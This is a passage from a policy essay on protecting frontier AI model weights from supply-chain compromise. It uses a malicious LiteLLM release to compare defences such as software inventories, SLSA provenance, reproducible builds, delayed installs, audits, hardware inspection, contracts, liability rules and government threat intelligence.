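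Nevo's account of the market partly supports the sceptic. An AI company bears only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage of its models could cause, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned to protect models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties at SL2, a security level that isn't meant to stop organised criminals.

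He replies that developers only need the option of reaching SL5 for now. The United States could develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them, and he argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress. A developer or the government could then put them into use when a model became important enough to national security. Thiergart and colleagues share this aim and want a laboratory to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

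This is a good answer to the charge that the requirements are pointless, since people accept measures in an emergency that they would otherwise reject. It's less convincing about cost. A developer can write a minimal version of its software and leave it unused until it is needed, and AI is making that cheaper. The developer can't do the same with a chip, because designing a custom accelerator and getting it into production usually takes two to three years, and it has to pay for most of that work before it knows whether it will want the extra protection. A developer without a custom chip could still strip down its software in six months, but would have to run it on the accelerators it already had.

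## Checking and governing the suppliers that remain

A developer that still buys accelerators, libraries and hosting can check what its suppliers send, but the available checks establish different things. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 is a good test case for them, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it after an attacker with stolen credentials pointed the pipeline at a lookalike source repository.

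| Method | What a good result establishes | The October release |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Which components and versions a system contains | Missed, but useful for finding affected machines |
| Build provenance | Which pipeline built a file, and from which source | Detected, if the customer checked the source's exact name |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the published source code | Detected |
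| Delayed adoption | Nobody has reported the version during the wait | Prevented |
| Source audit | Reviewers found no further flaws in the code they read | Missed, because the official source was clean |
| Hardware inspection | The tested parts behave and look as expected | Irrelevant |
| Two suppliers for one function | An attacker has to defeat both | Prevented only if two separate systems had to agree on the build |

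### Software inventories

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a program's components and their versions. It can't reveal that a component is malicious, but once someone reports a bad version, it helps the developer find every machine with that version, including those that received LiteLLM only because another tool installed it.

Companies had little time for that search in October. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems. A company with a searchable inventory might have replaced its credentials by then, but one that had to ask each team what it had installed probably couldn't have.

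The malicious files ran whenever Python started, so checking a machine for the package with the usual package-listing tool, which is a Python program, would run them again. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, relayed the company's advice to delete the files before using that tool. An inventory on a separate system avoids the problem.

Inventories also tend to leave out the tools used to build a program. A list of LiteLLM's contents would not have included Trivy, the scanner behind its March compromise, because Trivy was not part of the finished package.

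### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and how it was made. The main standard for software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines three levels for the build process:

1. The publisher supplies a record of how it built each file, but could get the record wrong or make it up.
2. A hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it harder to alter afterwards.
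3. The service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

At Level 3, an attacker who can edit a project's build instructions still shouldn't be able to forge the build record. But an accurate record is not evidence that the source code was safe.

After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". The malicious October release came from LiteLLM, so it would have passed that check.

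An automated comparison with the expected source name would have flagged LiteLLM's container image. Help Net Security reports that the image's build record gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm, and a person could easily miss the extra hyphen. Customers therefore have to decide in advance which source they expect and reject everything else. They also have to choose the right record to check, because PyPI's publishing attestations only identify the pipeline that uploaded a package. In October that was the genuine pipeline, so a check of the attestation would have passed.

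The attacker controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories, so they could also have passed the stricter test by putting the malware in the real one. The record would then have been correct. That would have been riskier, since the source is public and outsiders might have noticed the change. A newer part of SLSA also sets levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review each change. But this attacker held several engineers' credentials and could have supplied the second approval.

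According to early accounts of the October attack, the attacker also deleted the pipeline's logs, which left investigators with less evidence. A publisher can guard against this by sending its build records to a public log that even its own administrators can't edit.

In November LiteLLM moved to "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no long-term signing key to steal. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a malicious release signed.

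### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, often for trivial reasons such as a timestamp embedded in the file. Publishers have to remove these harmless differences before a mismatch is much evidence of tampering.

Rebuilding the software from source would probably have been the most reliable technical way to detect the malicious October release. According to IT-Administrator, the official source for that version on GitHub did not contain the malware, so an independent build would have produced a different file. Even a rough comparison would have shown startup files with no counterpart in the source. However, the attacker released seven builds for different operating systems, and a customer would have had to check each one it used.

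The comparison prevents an infection only if customers wait for the result before installing the software. A frontier developer can make sure of that by compiling important open-source packages itself and never installing the publisher's files. This would have kept the October malware out. SolarWinds' customers couldn't have done this because Orion's source code was private, but the company itself could have built Orion on two separate systems and compared the results.

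None of this helps when the source itself is malicious, because a faithful rebuild reproduces whatever a hostile maintainer wrote.

### Waiting before installing

Waiting even a day before installing new versions would have kept out the October release, because it was available for just over two and a half hours on the container registries and for less time everywhere else.

Many customers seem to have been safe already because they were downloading older versions. LiteLLM gets about 23 million downloads a week, or an average of roughly 230,000 in the 101 minutes before PyPI quarantined the malicious version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of that version. If those minutes were typical, around four in five downloads were of older versions. The estimate is rough because traffic varies through the day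 and security scanners also download packages.

Even customers who chose the cautious-sounding container label "main-stable" got the malicious build, because the label points to whichever build the publisher last assigned to it.

Even if every customer waited to install new packages, someone would usually find the malware, because security companies scan packages as soon as they appear. A careful attacker's code is more likely to go unnoticed until a customer installs it. FireEye found the SolarWinds code only because it had installed Orion and then suffered a break-in.

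The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that security fixes arrive late. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would otherwise install two malicious releases a year, and that a three-day wait stops 90 per cent of them but also delays six urgent fixes. The wait then prevents 1.8 malicious installations a year. If a break-in through an unpatched flaw does as much harm as a malicious release, waiting is worthwhile unless each delayed fix has more than a 30 per cent chance of letting an attacker in. AI tools that can turn a published fix into an attack within hours raise that chance, so a developer needs a way to review urgent fixes and install them early.

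In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry to give customers fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. But until LiteLLM publishes a fix, outsiders can't compare the new release with public source code, so customers have to rely more heavily on a pipeline that had shipped malware three weeks before the registry opened.

### Audits and certificates

In a source audit, specialists read the code and look for flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit its code and fixed several flaws, one of them critical. This probably made customers safer, but it couldn't have stopped a release whose malicious code was never in the official source. An audit of LiteLLM's credentials would have had a better chance of stopping it, because it might have found the leaked master key.

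Buyers rarely have the staff to audit a supplier, so they tend to ask for a certificate. On 8 September LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor's opinion on how a company's controls worked over a set period. By then the master key had been exposed for 104 days and still worked. The auditor may have been right about the period examined, which could have ended before the leak. But a customer who asked for evidence of good security that month, six weeks before the malicious release, would have received the new report.

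Certificates help screen out bad suppliers, because a supplier with no controls would struggle to get one, but they are a poor way to decide which suppliers to allow near the weights.

### Inspecting hardware and doubling suppliers

The draft SL5 standard would have a developer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to confirm that the host machine can't read protected memory, and that the chips produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. These tests show that the security features work, but a chip with a hidden circuit could pass all of them. The draft therefore adds X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards.

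As with the Supermicro boards, sampling is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If one chip in 1,000 carries a hidden circuit, inspectors would need to examine almost 3,000 chips from a very large delivery to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, even if they always recognise the circuit when they examine an altered chip.

A second supplier protects the weights only if an attacker has to defeat both, as with two encryption devices on the same line. Running a rival product beside LiteLLM would not have protected a customer whose LiteLLM machine was infected. Two build systems under separate control would have protected customers much better, if LiteLLM had published only files that were identical from both. NIST also warns, in its explanatory text for this control, that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings.

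For a frontier developer, the cheapest useful combination is probably to wait a few days before installing new package releases, build important packages from their official source, and keep a searchable inventory of the software it uses. A hostile maintainer as patient as Jia Tan, who spent about two years earning trust before backdooring XZ Utils, could still evade all three measures.

### What the rules require and whom they bind

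Most of the detailed requirements for suppliers are voluntary, and the binding laws say little about suppliers.

| Text | What it covers | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | Supplier security that matches the developer's own | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it |
| RAND's SL4 | SLSA Level 3 for all software, and audited hardware | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it |
| Draft SL5 standard | Supplier inventories and reviews, rules for subcontractors, hardware tests | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it |
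| Guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, March 2026 | Advice on AI supply-chain risks | Nobody |
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 | A security framework for AI that the defence department acquires | The department, and its contractors through procurement rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | Developers that offer such models in the EU |

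RAND's SL3 rule is sensible for a cloud host, which can afford security as good as the developer's. It is much harder to apply to a small software company, and it can't be applied to a package maintained by a volunteer. A developer that followed the rule literally would have to drop many of its suppliers or take over their work.

SL4 shifts the focus from the supplier's general security to evidence about each product. This suits open-source software better, because a developer can compile a package in its own Level 3 pipeline without asking the maintainer for anything. Doing so would give the developer excellent evidence about its own build but no new evidence about the code, so XZ Utils could have passed through such a pipeline with its backdoor intact.

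Chapter 3.8 of the draft SL5 standard covers the widest range of suppliers. A developer would keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. The developer would assess suppliers continuously and write security requirements into their contracts, which the suppliers would pass on to their subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues also call for due diligence on "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", meaning a supplier's suppliers and the companies that supply them.

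The Mercor breach shows why an AI developer might look beyond its direct suppliers, the only ones the inventory covers. The developer's due diligence would have had to extend past Mercor and LiteLLM to Trivy, a fifth party. Contract terms would have reached Trivy only if each company in the chain had a contract with the next, and companies often install open-source tools without one.

The chapter gives little detail on method. For most of its controls, Thiergart and colleagues refer the reader to a NIST guide, SP 800-161, and they set no SLSA level. Under "Supply Chain Security", Appendix A lists only two open questions, both about screening incoming data. Elsewhere in the appendix, they ask the harder hardware question of whether accelerators that meet the standard will be available in time. Some protections also depend on government help. Private companies can use the Trusted Foundry programme,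 through which the US government vets chip suppliers, only if they are contracting for the government.

NIST's 800-series publications, including SP 800-161 and the draft SP 800-239, are voluntary for private companies unless a law or contract requires them. The guidance that the NSA and allied agencies issued in March is also voluntary, though a developer that ignored it might find that hard to justify after a breach.

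Section 1513 could have more force. It orders the US defence department to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and the risks it lists include supply-chain problems such as counterfeit parts. A company that refuses the terms can lose the contract, so this gives the department influence, but only over developers that want its business.

The EU AI Act applies more broadly, but it requires "adequate" cybersecurity, a term that leaves much room for dispute between a developer and its regulator. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't specify which supplier checks to perform.

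### What the developers commit to

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to listing supplier controls. The security standard for its more dangerous models included software inventories, supply-chain security, controls on which programs may run, and hardware procurement. Anthropic also said it would document how models on other companies' machines would meet the same criteria. In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with one that relies more on a separate safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

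OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes secure development and supply chains among its examples of security controls. OpenAI announced more specific measures in its notices about the Mixpanel and Axios incidents, but these came only after a failure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels and recommends protection in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. As written, this is the most demanding of the three, since SL4 includes SLSA Level 3 for all software. But it is only a recommendation for a future capability, and the framework has no supplier rules of its own.

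None of the three companies explains in these documents how it verifies a supplier's claims, or what it would do if a supplier it couldn't replace refused its terms. Withholding some details is reasonable, because a public list of the suppliers that can access the weights would help a thief choose a target. But a developer could publish its minimum requirements, or let an outside auditor confirm that it enforces them, without naming its suppliers.

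### Contracts

Developers can act sooner than anyone else because they choose their suppliers and can change contracts at renewal. Contracts work best with suppliers that need the business and are easy to replace, such as Mixpanel, which OpenAI could stop using.

Such measures work badly with a dominant chipmaker. Even a large AI company can't easily stop buying from NVIDIA, and a small one has to accept its standard terms. A few protections don't need the chipmaker's cooperation. According to Thiergart and colleagues, one is to run only larger, verified blocks of code on the accelerators, though this could complicate the developer's own software.

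A contract also can't undo a theft. To take invented figures, suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from a developer, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and the stolen weights were worth $1 billion. The supplier would pay at most 0.1 per cent of the loss, which gives it little reason to spend more on security. A developer could demand a higher cap, but many suppliers would refuse or raise their prices.

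Developers would have more influence over suppliers if they all made the same demands. The SL5 Task Force's draft could be a common starting point, and a small laboratory could copy it into a contract at no cost. But no developer has to follow the draft, so a supplier that doesn't need a particular developer's business may ignore it.

### Liability and standards for suppliers

The case for putting the duty on suppliers is that they can fix a flaw once for all their customers. AMI can correct its controller firmware, while its thousands of indirect customers can only wait for the fix. A legal minimum would also protect small customers that have no power to negotiate.

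The EU has gone furthest in regulating suppliers. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to handle security flaws properly and keep a software inventory. Most of the Act's requirements take effect in December 2027. It mostly exempts people who publish open-source code without making money from it. This is fair to unpaid maintainers like Lasse Collin, but it means the law doesn't cover many of the packages on a developer's machines.

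Liability is also a weak remedy when someone copies the weights secretly, because the developer may never learn of the theft. If it does, it has to show which supplier was responsible. If an intruder reached the weights using information from Mercor, Mercor could blame LiteLLM, and LiteLLM could blame Trivy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so an AI company couldn't use it to recover the value of its weights.

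Standards avoid the problem of proof because a regulator can enforce them before anything goes wrong. But they take years to write, and LiteLLM's SOC 2 report shows that a supplier can satisfy an auditor and still have a serious security weakness.

### Government mapping, lists and intelligence

Nevo thinks the market won't produce enough security without government help. Under his plan, the US Commerce Department would map AI's hardware and software supply chains, following components from manufacture to deployment. The map would include open-source software, components that only one company makes, the cost and performance of alternatives, and shipping routes where someone could tamper with a delivery.

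No developer could make such a map alone, because it can't compel its suppliers' suppliers to answer questions. If the department shared the map, it would help small developers as well as large ones. But the map would take a long time to compile, and parts of it would soon be out of date. A spy could also use it to choose which shipment to intercept, so the department would have to guard it closely and limit who received it.

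Nevo also suggests that the government consider lists of trusted suppliers with stringent security standards. Small developers would not have to vet those suppliers themselves, and suppliers might improve their security to win the business that inclusion would bring. But a list would probably favour large, established companies, whose record is mixed. Many federal agencies would have vouched for SolarWinds before 2020. Approval would also have to cover each new version, because a malicious release can follow a safe one within a day, as happened with LiteLLM, and reviewing every version would delay security fixes.

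A strategic reserve of critical components, another of Nevo's ideas, would address developers' weak bargaining position more directly. A developer that lost confidence in a supplier could draw on stock that inspectors had already checked. The reserve would be expensive and would age quickly. If the best accelerators doubled in performance every two years, chips stored for four years would have a quarter of the performance of new ones.

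Government seems most useful as a source of threat intelligence. Nevo wants the US intelligence agencies to collect information specifically on state threats to AI systems, report it regularly and speed up security clearances so that key people in industry can receive it. A warning that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated a particular supplier could help more than years of questionnaires, and perhaps only government can give it. Threat intelligence also costs much less than a reserve and doesn't delay anyone's updates.

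Agencies would have to make a deliberate effort to include small developers, because these may have no staff with the security clearance to receive a warning. Agencies also sometimes withhold warnings to protect a source, or because they are using the same flaw. A developer would find it hard to act immediately on a warning about a chipmaker or a major cloud host. It could take its weights offline or watch the supplier's equipment more closely, but it might have nowhere else to run the model.
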